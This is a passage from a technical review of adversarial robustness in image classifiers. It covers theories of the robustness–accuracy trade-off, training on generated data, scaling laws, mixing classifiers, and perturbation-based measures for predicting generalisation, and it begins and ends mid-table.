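| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Directions that hold only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can overwrite them. The 16 highest-variance directions are harder to overwrite but generalise poorly. This is direct evidence that ordinary networks can use small-scale patterns that robust ones must largely ignore. It does not show whether more data would let a robust network recover the lost accuracy from larger patterns.

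Prach and Lampert trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. They made more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation equal, so the gain came from the data. Extra computation alone helped less, and its benefit levelled off.

Robust networks also fitted the existing training set almost perfectly, so model size was not yet the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert expect larger models to become useful once the training set is much larger.

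### When the model is too simple

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a trade-off can exist among simple classifiers even if a more complex one avoids it. In one of the paper's tasks, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
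|---|---|---|
| Use one feature | 51% | 51% |
| Add up 10,001 features | 97.7% | about 0% |
| Round each feature to +1 or −1, then add up all 10,001 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

On average, the sum of the features favours the correct class by only about 200, while the attacker can shift it by 5,000. Rounding removes the perturbation completely. For linear classifiers that add up some of the features, Nakkiran proved that

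adversarial loss + (clean loss)^γ ≥ 1

where both losses are error rates and γ is a constant that depends on the budget. When clean loss is close to zero, adversarial loss must be close to one. More data would not help a linear classifier here, but one extra operation would.

Schmidt and colleagues used almost the same task to explain why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a fixed layer that pushes pixels towards black or white greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. A similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

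Rounding is a repair that takes little computation, but Nakkiran also constructed a task for which no such repair exists. As in Prach and Lampert's task, a small fragile feature reveals the label, and the robust features determine it through a complicated function. Any robust classifier must compute that function, which takes exponential time.

Training may also fail to find a robust solution that the network could represent. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that training favours simple, easily fitted features over complex robust ones.

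### How many parameters robustness needs

Fitting a training set robustly takes far fewer parameters than classifying new inputs robustly, according to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022). A network with about Nd parameters can robustly fit N well-separated training examples with d features each. Classifying new inputs robustly may require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a straight boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number grows exponentially with k instead. These are worst-case results, so photographs may not need such large networks.

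Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit that covers almost any type of model. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

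A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √d. A model needs about nd parameters to keep that constant from growing with d.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, many common distributions have a property called isoperimetry, which means a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is unlikely to fit both labels, and the probability that it fits n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula above.

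For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, and a WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters. Under the law, this network's minimum Lipschitz constant is only about twice that of a network with 154 million parameters, since √(154/36) is about 2. A lack of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain most of its low robust accuracy.

Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. For this estimate, they replaced the number of pixels with an "effective dimension" about a hundred times smaller. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. Multiplied by 14 million pictures, that would give 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which no one knows well.

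The law also concerns fitting noisy training labels closely, which may not be necessary for good test performance. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping can avoid the limit by ending training before the model fits the noise. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping prevents much of the loss of robust accuracy.

Later work has extended the law to other kinds of data. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker limit of √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. They also found a limit of n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. This second limit is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, and it matters only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proved that the original rate also holds for certain kinds of dependent examples. *Does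 Order Matter* (2026) describes other extensions to common classification losses.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one simplified type of network remained fragile at every size, while another reached the law's limit on smoothness once it had about nd parameters.

### What should happen as data and models grow

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers increase only the amount of data or only the size of the model.

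| Explanation | More data, same model | Larger model, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples to estimate the robust classifier | Robust accuracy keeps rising after clean accuracy levels off | Little change |
| A poor rule for choosing among models that fit | The clean-accuracy gap eventually closes | The gap can remain |
| Perturbations that change the true answer | The gap remains and may grow | The gap remains |
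| A model class that is too simple | The gap remains | The gap closes once the class includes an accurate, robust classifier |
| Too few parameters for a smooth fit | Fitting noisy labels smoothly becomes harder | A smoother fit becomes possible |

For CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that the trade-off comes mainly from limited data. Robust networks can fit the training images but do much worse on new ones, and adding unlabelled images raises both clean and robust accuracy without a larger network. The clean-accuracy gap also shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled images, which is what their theory predicts.

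Model size still matters. Wu, Song and colleagues' larger vision transformer did better than their smaller one on both clean and perturbed pictures. A network that can fit 50,000 pictures robustly may be too small to fit several million, so a shortage of parameters could become the main obstacle as training sets grow.

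## What extra data, larger models and combined classifiers achieve

If a shortage of training images causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, more images should recover some of it, but real ones are hard to obtain. The early gains from unlabelled data relied on the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, which its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive images. Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which generate realistic images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps.

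### Training on generated pictures

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adapted robust self-training to generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, they took a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier that had both learned from the 50,000 training pictures. The diffusion model produced a million new pictures and the classifier labelled them. They then trained a robust network to minimise

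α · (worst-case loss on real pictures) + (1 − α) · (worst-case loss on generated pictures)

where α sets the share of real pictures in each training batch. The table compares their networks with earlier or otherwise similar ones of the same design, trained without generated pictures.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% → 86.94% | 57.14% → 63.58% |
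| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.90% → 90.83% | 74.50% → 78.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.86% → 60.46% | 30.03% → 33.49% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.15% | 56.83% → 60.90% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-152 | 68.74% → 68.78% | 44.44% → 45.30% |

Robust accuracy rose in all five rows, and clean accuracy barely changed in three of them. With 100 million generated images and longer training, the first network reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy.

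It is surprising that generated pictures help, since the CIFAR-10 generator learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. Gowal and colleagues argue that a new picture helps if it resembles real ones without copying a training picture. Blending pairs of training pictures, a common way to add variety, produces pictures that are too close to the training set. When they looked for the closest match to each blended picture, 90% of the matches were training pictures and only 4% were test pictures. For pictures from a diffusion model, training and test pictures each made up 29% of the matches, and most of the rest were other generated pictures.

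Even very crude generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled coloured blurs from it. Adding these to the training data raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points, while images from a diffusion model raised it by 6.29. The labels didn't need to be very accurate either. When the classifier that labelled the images was only 74.47% accurate, instead of the usual 95.68%, the network still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with about 54.4% without generated images.

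Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a newer diffusion model. They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures inside an image-recognition network. The new model improved FID from 3.28 to 1.82 (lower is better). With a million generated pictures and the same batch size and training length, a WideResNet-28-10 went from 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy to 91.43% and 63.96%. This time clean accuracy gained more than robust accuracy. Some of the gain came from better labels, because the new model could generate pictures of a requested class. In shorter runs, generating pictures without requesting a class lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9.

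The number of images also mattered, up to a point. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for the same network and number of training steps.

| Generated pictures | Clean, end of training | Robust, best point | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
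| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points in the first row and not at all in the third. Adding more than half a million generated images helps little unless training also lasts longer. With 20 million generated images, training for six times as many epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30% and clean accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54%. Without generated images, doubling the training time slightly lowered both accuracies.

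Adversarial training had therefore not been extracting all the usable information in the 50,000 real pictures. But the method still traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. With a million generated pictures, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points without improving robust accuracy.

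### A scaling law for robust training

How far can this go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work it out for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54, and each network trained on each picture about once. They then fitted a formula for the loss L on perturbed test pictures. With N parameters and D pictures, it simplifies to

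L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a minimum that neither change can lower. Lower-quality images raise this minimum and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss L into accuracy, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. The predicted limit comes from putting numbers into the two formulas.

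| Case | Network term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million pictures, FID 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Unlimited parameters and pictures, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and pictures, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 90% |

The last row shows the paper's best-known prediction, a plateau near 90%, which assumes a perfect image generator. With the best generator in the study, the plateau would be about 84%, even with unlimited scale.

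These limits are less certain than they look, because they extend the straight line far beyond the highest measured accuracies, which were in the low seventies. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, which gives a floor of 0.52 for perfect pictures, or about 87% by the same conversion.

We also can't tell from the formula whether the clean-accuracy gap would close as networks and datasets grow. L is the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, so it adds the clean loss to five times a measure of how much the outputs change under attack. A network could lower L by making fewer clean errors, by becoming more stable, or by improving one enough to outweigh a loss on the other.

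The formula worked well as a guide to training. It implied that the previous record holder, Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more pictures. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and its clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11% against 93.25%). Their largest run trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million pictures, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which the paper rounds to 74%.

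That run took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. That is 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. By their formula, the best use of that much computation would be a network with a few trillion parameters, trained on tens of trillions of pictures. They conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs better training algorithms and network designs.

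The forecast applies to WideResNets trained in one particular way. A vision transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues later beat the best of them on both clean and attacked images, so other designs may have a different limit. But its lead of 1.3 percentage points in robust accuracy is much too small to test for a plateau at 84% or 90%.

### Do people do better?

The human level in that estimate comes from a small test in the same paper. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including about 632 that it also got wrong when they were clean. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the clean ones. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions, and at least 21% lower for each person.

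The estimate assumes that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, although nobody classified them. People averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the difficult pictures, so their estimated accuracy is (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or 90.46%.

The human score isn't directly comparable to a network's robust accuracy, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. A search for changes that fool people might find worse ones. Some of the human errors also have nothing to do with the attack. People got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, and if that is 25% below their clean score, they missed between 11% and 15% of the same pictures when clean, so roughly a third of their mistakes would have happened anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure closely matches the predicted plateau, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because there were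 only three participants and the plateau differs by several points between formulas.

The pictures are stronger evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning the original label no longer seemed to fit. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for instance seeing a dog where there had been a horse, and the rest showed nothing clear.

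A perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture appears to show, which matters for the dispute over how to define an adversarial error. This happened on at most 7% of the test set for this network. The share probably depends on the network under attack, because earlier research found that perturbations made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against standard ones. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

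Invalid pictures may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. A network trained to label such a picture "horse" learns something false about dogs, which could lower its clean accuracy. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Combining a standard and a robust network

Instead of asking one network to do both jobs, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run two and mix their outputs. If g(x) is the standard network's list of class probabilities and h(x) the robust network's, the combined classifier uses

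(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

with α between ½ and 1. The standard network has no defence of its own, so an attacker may be able to make it completely certain of a wrong class. That adds at most 1 − α to the wrong class. If the robust network still puts the right class ahead by a margin m, it adds α · m to the right class's lead. The combination is therefore safe whenever

m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25. Suppose the true class is dog. The table shows three pictures.

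| Picture | Standard network | Robust network | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog 0.99, cat 0.01 | dog 0.35, cat 0.40 | dog 0.48, cat 0.32 | Right |
| Attacked | dog 0, cat 1 | dog 0.60, cat 0.20 | dog 0.48, cat 0.36 | Right |
| Attacked | dog 0, cat 1 | dog 0.45, cat 0.30 | dog 0.36, cat 0.44 | Wrong |

In the first row, the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake because the robust network had low confidence. In the last row, the robust network was right, but not confident enough to outweigh the standard network. The method works only if robust networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong on clean pictures and high confidence when they are right on attacked ones. Bai, Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in robust networks. Standard networks show the reverse, and are often most confident when an attack has made them misclassify a picture.

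Mixing probabilities also works better than mixing raw scores, because raw scores are unbounded, while a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage the standard network can do. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), an earlier version of this work, used the margin condition to prove robustness when the robust network has its own certificate.

Adaptive smoothing lets α vary from picture to picture. A third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, raises α when a picture looks attacked. Bai, Anderson and colleagues proved that an ideal rule for α would make the combination right whenever either network is right, but that rule requires the true label, so it can't be used to choose α in practice. An attacker can also try to fool the third network into keeping α low, which favors the standard network, and such detectors work best against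 the kinds of attack they trained on. Bai, Anderson and colleagues therefore included attacks on the detector in both training and testing.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network and improves the confidence gap directly. It keeps α fixed, converts the standard network's output to probability 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest, and reshapes the robust network's scores so that clear leads grow much more than narrow ones. Cubing, for example, turns scores of 2 and 1 into 8 and 1, but scores of 1.1 and 1 into only 1.33 and 1. The real transformation has three adjustable numbers. A search over 512 combinations picks the one that leaves the fewest confident mistakes on clean pictures while keeping a chosen share of the robust network's correct predictions under attack. The search takes seconds once an attack on a small set of pictures has finished, and neither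 network needs retraining.

The table compares both methods with the most robust single networks of 2023. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Best single network, 2023 | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.23%, 68.06% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22%, 42.67% | 85.21%, 38.72% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
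| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.92%, 59.56% | | 81.48%, 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.87 points. Changing the weight on robustness within a single network usually loses far more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained.

Two networks with a mixing rule still make up a single classifier, so their success shows that the task itself doesn't force a robust classifier down to 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Much of the clean accuracy a robust network loses must come from the way it is built and trained. The trade-off could still remain when everything else is equal, because the combination runs two networks instead of one, and its standard network can train on much larger image collections, such as the full ImageNet-21k. Lowering α lets the standard network correct more of the robust network's mistakes on clean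 images, but also lets an attacker overrule more of the robust network's correct answers. The robust network's confidence in those mistakes overlaps with its confidence in those correct answers, so no setting of α separates them completely.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) also adds to a trained robust network without retraining it, but works inside the network. For each internal channel, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values over the training data. It then replaces any value close enough to the mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 2 and the cut-off distance is 0.1, a value of 1.95 becomes 2 and a value of 2.3 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

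Clean accuracy barely changes, but the apparent gain in robustness under AutoAttack vanished under the BPDA attack. This is because replacing a range of values with a constant makes the gradient zero across that range, as thermometer encoding does.

### How much of the input space a class takes up

More data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy from 44% to nearly 75%, but these gains don't show what has changed inside the networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that the change is in the size of the region a network assigns to each class. They start from images of random noise and adjust the pixels until the network gives a chosen class, such as cat, a probability above 0.9. Repeating this yields a large sample of images that the network confidently classifies as cats, most of which look like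 noise to a person.

They then measure how many dimensions the sample spreads across. One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the sample's principal directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because nearly all the spread lies in one direction.

The confident region of a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy has about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class have about 10. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy falls as the dimension of this region rises, and the most robust networks have a dimension of about 250. The pattern is the same for ImageNet networks. The confident region of a standard ResNet-50 has more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

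Salvatore and colleagues explain this geometrically. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so a small change is enough to enter it. In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional region of a D-dimensional space is at least about (D − d)/6. This lower bound is 470 when d is 250 and 2 when d is 3,060. The largest change an attacker can make at 8/255 has a squared length of about 3.

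This fits the fragility of standard networks well but the failures of robust ones less well. If the regions were typically hundreds of units away, attacks of squared length 3 would almost never succeed, yet they fool even the best of these networks on about a quarter of test pictures. An attacker only needs to push a picture across the nearest class boundary, which can be much closer than the region where the network is 90% sure of another class.

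The correlation across 18 networks supports the prediction, which the test could have contradicted, and the repeat on ImageNet makes a fluke less likely. Salvatore and colleagues plot the relationship without giving a coefficient. Even a correlation of −0.8 among 18 independent networks would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.9. These networks aren't independent, because they come from one leaderboard and many share training methods and generated pictures.

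The correlation also does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training could produce both separately. The fixed threshold of 0.9 could also explain the correlation. Standard networks often give correct pictures a probability above 0.95, while robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. A probability of 0.9 is therefore unusually high for a robust network, and the inputs that reach it may occupy fewer dimensions for that reason alone. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would test this. A more direct test of causation would train networks to shrink these high-confidence regions and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

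The dimension seems to have little to do with clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, one of the 18, is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean pictures than the standard network, although networks that robust have less than a tenth of the standard network's dimension. If Salvatore and colleagues are right about the cause of adversarial examples, a network can lose most of this excess volume and still perform almost as well on clean pictures.

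## Perturbed-data performance as a predictor of generalisation

Models that have not been trained to resist attacks still differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their input. If the less sensitive models also did better on new clean data, researchers could use sensitivity to choose a good model without a labelled test set. Studies have found strong positive relationships between low sensitivity and performance on clean data, negative relationships, and no relationship. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the perturbations and in how researchers score their effects.

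### Sensitivity to tiny random changes

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They used four image datasets, varied the network size, optimiser and learning rate, and in most experiments kept only networks with perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy. The generalisation gap of such a network nearly equals its test error, which avoids the ambiguity in Szegedy and colleagues' six models, where the least sensitive model had the smallest gap but the highest test error.

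Their main measure uses the Jacobian, J, which lists how fast each output probability changes as each input value changes. Its norm, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding random noise with a small variance s² to every input value changes the outputs by an expected squared distance of about s²‖J‖², so the norm measures average rather than worst-case sensitivity.

On all four datasets, networks with a smaller norm tended to have a smaller gap. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Training on correct labels instead of random ones lowered both the norm and the gap, as did data augmentation and updating the parameters on small batches instead of the whole dataset.

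Part of this relationship probably reflects how confident the networks are. With two classes, the rate of change of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the rate of change of the difference between the two scores. This factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so two networks whose scores are equally sensitive to the input can have norms that differ 24-fold. When Novak and colleagues used raw scores instead of probabilities, the norm predicted test performance less well. Confidence also makes the norm unreliable for individual pictures. The pictures with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified pictures had norms far below those of correctly classified ones.

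### A competition to predict the generalisation gap

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, asked participants to write a program that predicts which networks generalise badly. The program received a trained image classifier and its training pictures, but no test pictures, and had to return a higher number for networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The organisers trained nearly all the networks to about 100% training accuracy, but the test accuracy of two networks of the same design could differ by as much as 20 points.

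For each pair of networks, the program gives each network a number. The score measures how much knowing which number is higher reduces uncertainty about which network has the larger generalisation gap, as a share of the initial uncertainty. If deeper networks had larger gaps, a program could score well just by detecting depth. The organisers therefore calculated the score among networks that shared settings such as depth and learning rate, repeated this for different combinations of settings, and kept the lowest result.

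Participants report the score multiplied by 100. If the two networks in a pair are equally likely to have the larger gap, and the program orders a fraction q of the pairs correctly, the score is 100 · [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)].

| Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 12 |
| 80% | 28 |
| 90% | 53 |
| 100% | 100 |

A program that put 80% of the pairs in the wrong order would also score 28, so the score measures how informative a number is, not whether sensitive networks generalise better or worse.

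Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) describe the runner-up in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. Their program edits training pictures, for example by flipping them, brightening them or reducing them to outlines, and adds up penalties. If the predicted class stays the same, the penalty is the change in its probability, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 0.15. If the predicted class changes, the penalty is a fixed number that depends on the edit. In the best version, it was 12 for a flip with extra colour saturation, 6 for a flip alone, 3 for outlines and 1 for brightness. Mistakes after mild edits get the largest penalties because those edits should not change a good model's prediction.

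This version scored 41.8 on the competition's public tasks but 10.6 on the private ones, equivalent to ordering about 86% and 69% of pairs correctly. Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment, so they may have fitted them too closely to the public tasks. Another version included a small adversarial perturbation and scored 33.67 on the public tasks and 9.16 on the private ones. It also used different penalties for other edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial perturbation.

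### Perturbation response curves

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, used the competition's networks to test a measure based on many sizes of perturbation instead of one. For a given network, the method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of training pictures and pair each one with another picture, from either the same class or a different one.
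2. Blend each pair, giving the second picture a share α and the first a share 1 − α.
3. Raise α from 0 towards 0.5 and record the accuracy at each step, which gives the perturbation response curve.
4. At each α, add up the area under the curve so far. Plot these totals beside those of an ideal network whose accuracy stays at 100%.

The Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality, is the area between the two plots of totals divided by the area under the ideal plot. The ideal network scores zero, and more sensitive networks score higher. The Pal-score divides the area under the network's plot for the largest 60% of perturbations by the area under the same plot for the smallest 10%.

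Suppose three networks all start at 100% accuracy and end at 70%:

| How accuracy falls | Accuracy at the largest α | Gi-score |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the second half of the range | 70% | 0.025 |
| Steadily | 70% | 0.100 |
| Only in the first half of the range | 70% | 0.175 |

Testing only at the largest α would give these networks the same score. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs of networks like this, in which the network whose accuracy fell sooner had the larger generalisation gap.

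With blends from the same class, the Gi-score averaged 21.4 on the competition's scale across eight tasks with 550 networks. Accuracy at α = 0.5 alone scored 17.5. The competition winner's method, which combines that accuracy with a measure of how well the network separates classes internally, also scored 21.4. Combining the Gi-score with accuracy at α = 0.5 raised the average to 23.6.

Results varied widely around these averages. The Gi-score's result was 42.4 for networks trained on pictures of flowers but only 0.8 for one group of CIFAR-10 networks. Schiff and colleagues also chose blending after trying other perturbations, including random noise, on the networks and datasets they tested, so the scores may overstate how well the method would work on new networks.

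### Rotation, colour and the choice of formula

In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested 150 ImageNet models by rotating each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removing its colour, and comparing the predictions before and after. Their score, effective invariance, is √(p · p′) if the predicted class stays the same, where p and p′ are the probabilities of that class before and after, and zero otherwise.

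For rotation, the average score had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on the standard validation images and on several sets of less typical images. The correlation was also above 0.9 for 90 CIFAR-10 models.

The score rises with confidence as well as stability. A model that gives the same class a probability of 0.5 both times is perfectly stable but scores 0.5, while one that goes from 0.9 to 0.8 scores 0.85. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures only how much the list of probabilities changes. On the standard pictures, its correlation with accuracy was −0.86, so the probabilities of more accurate models tended to change less. On three harder sets, the correlation ranged from −0.30 to +0.13. The drop in accuracy after rotation also stopped tracking accuracy on harder pictures. Changing the formula can therefore remove most of the relationship even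 when the predictions stay the same.

Training data may explain much of the remaining relationship between accuracy and invariance. Fifty of the 150 models were trained on large datasets beyond the standard training set, and they tended to be both more accurate and more invariant. More varied data could improve both without either causing the other.

### Adversarial distance on ImageNet

Adversarial changes gave the opposite sign in Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a comparison of 18 ImageNet models. For pictures that a model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make it choose a random wrong class. They found that this distance fell as accuracy rose, and for the ℓ∞ norm they fitted

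average distance = 0.029 · ln(clean error) + 0.062

This gives an average distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. A more accurate model gets more of the difficult pictures right, and these may be easier to attack, which could lower its average distance. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 327 pictures that all 18 models classified correctly, and found the same trend.

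A more serious problem is that the formula describes only six models, those on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model beat them on both accuracy and distance. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because a model is excluded if another has both higher accuracy and a larger distance. The slope is therefore weak evidence about models in general. MobileNet-0.50, for example, is both inaccurate (59.1%) and one of the easiest to attack. Within three families of networks, deeper versions were generally more accurate and slightly more robust to ℓ∞ changes, the reverse of the overall trend.

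The formula also gives a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy, although the best standard ImageNet model in VanillaBench has 91.0%. The ℓ2 results have a separate weakness, because Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels to allow for different image sizes. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by the full number makes models with larger inputs look less robust than they are.

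### How relative degradation can reverse the sign

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher clean accuracy tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544 (p = 0.011) across 21 models that forecast electricity data, weather and other series. They damaged the recent history given to each model and scored its forecast against the true future. The two mild faults were a brief spike shifted in time and a broken relationship between series. The two severe faults were a false change of trend with missing data and a sensor failure that spreads to other series.

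They ranked robustness by relative degradation, which is the error with the fault divided by the clean error, minus 1. This measure can produce a negative correlation by itself. Suppose a fault adds exactly 10 to every model's error:

| Clean error | Error with the fault | Increase | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 2,000% |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 10 | 1,250% |
| 1.0 | 11.0 | 10 | 1,000% |

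The model with the lowest clean error still makes the best forecasts after the fault, but it ranks as the least robust by relative degradation. Clean accuracy has a rank correlation of +1 with final accuracy and −1 with robustness defined this way.

Something similar happens in the real results. The next table gives the ranks of five of the 21 models, where 1 is best. The naive forecast repeats the last value it received.

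| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Clean rank | Rank by relative degradation | Rank by error with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
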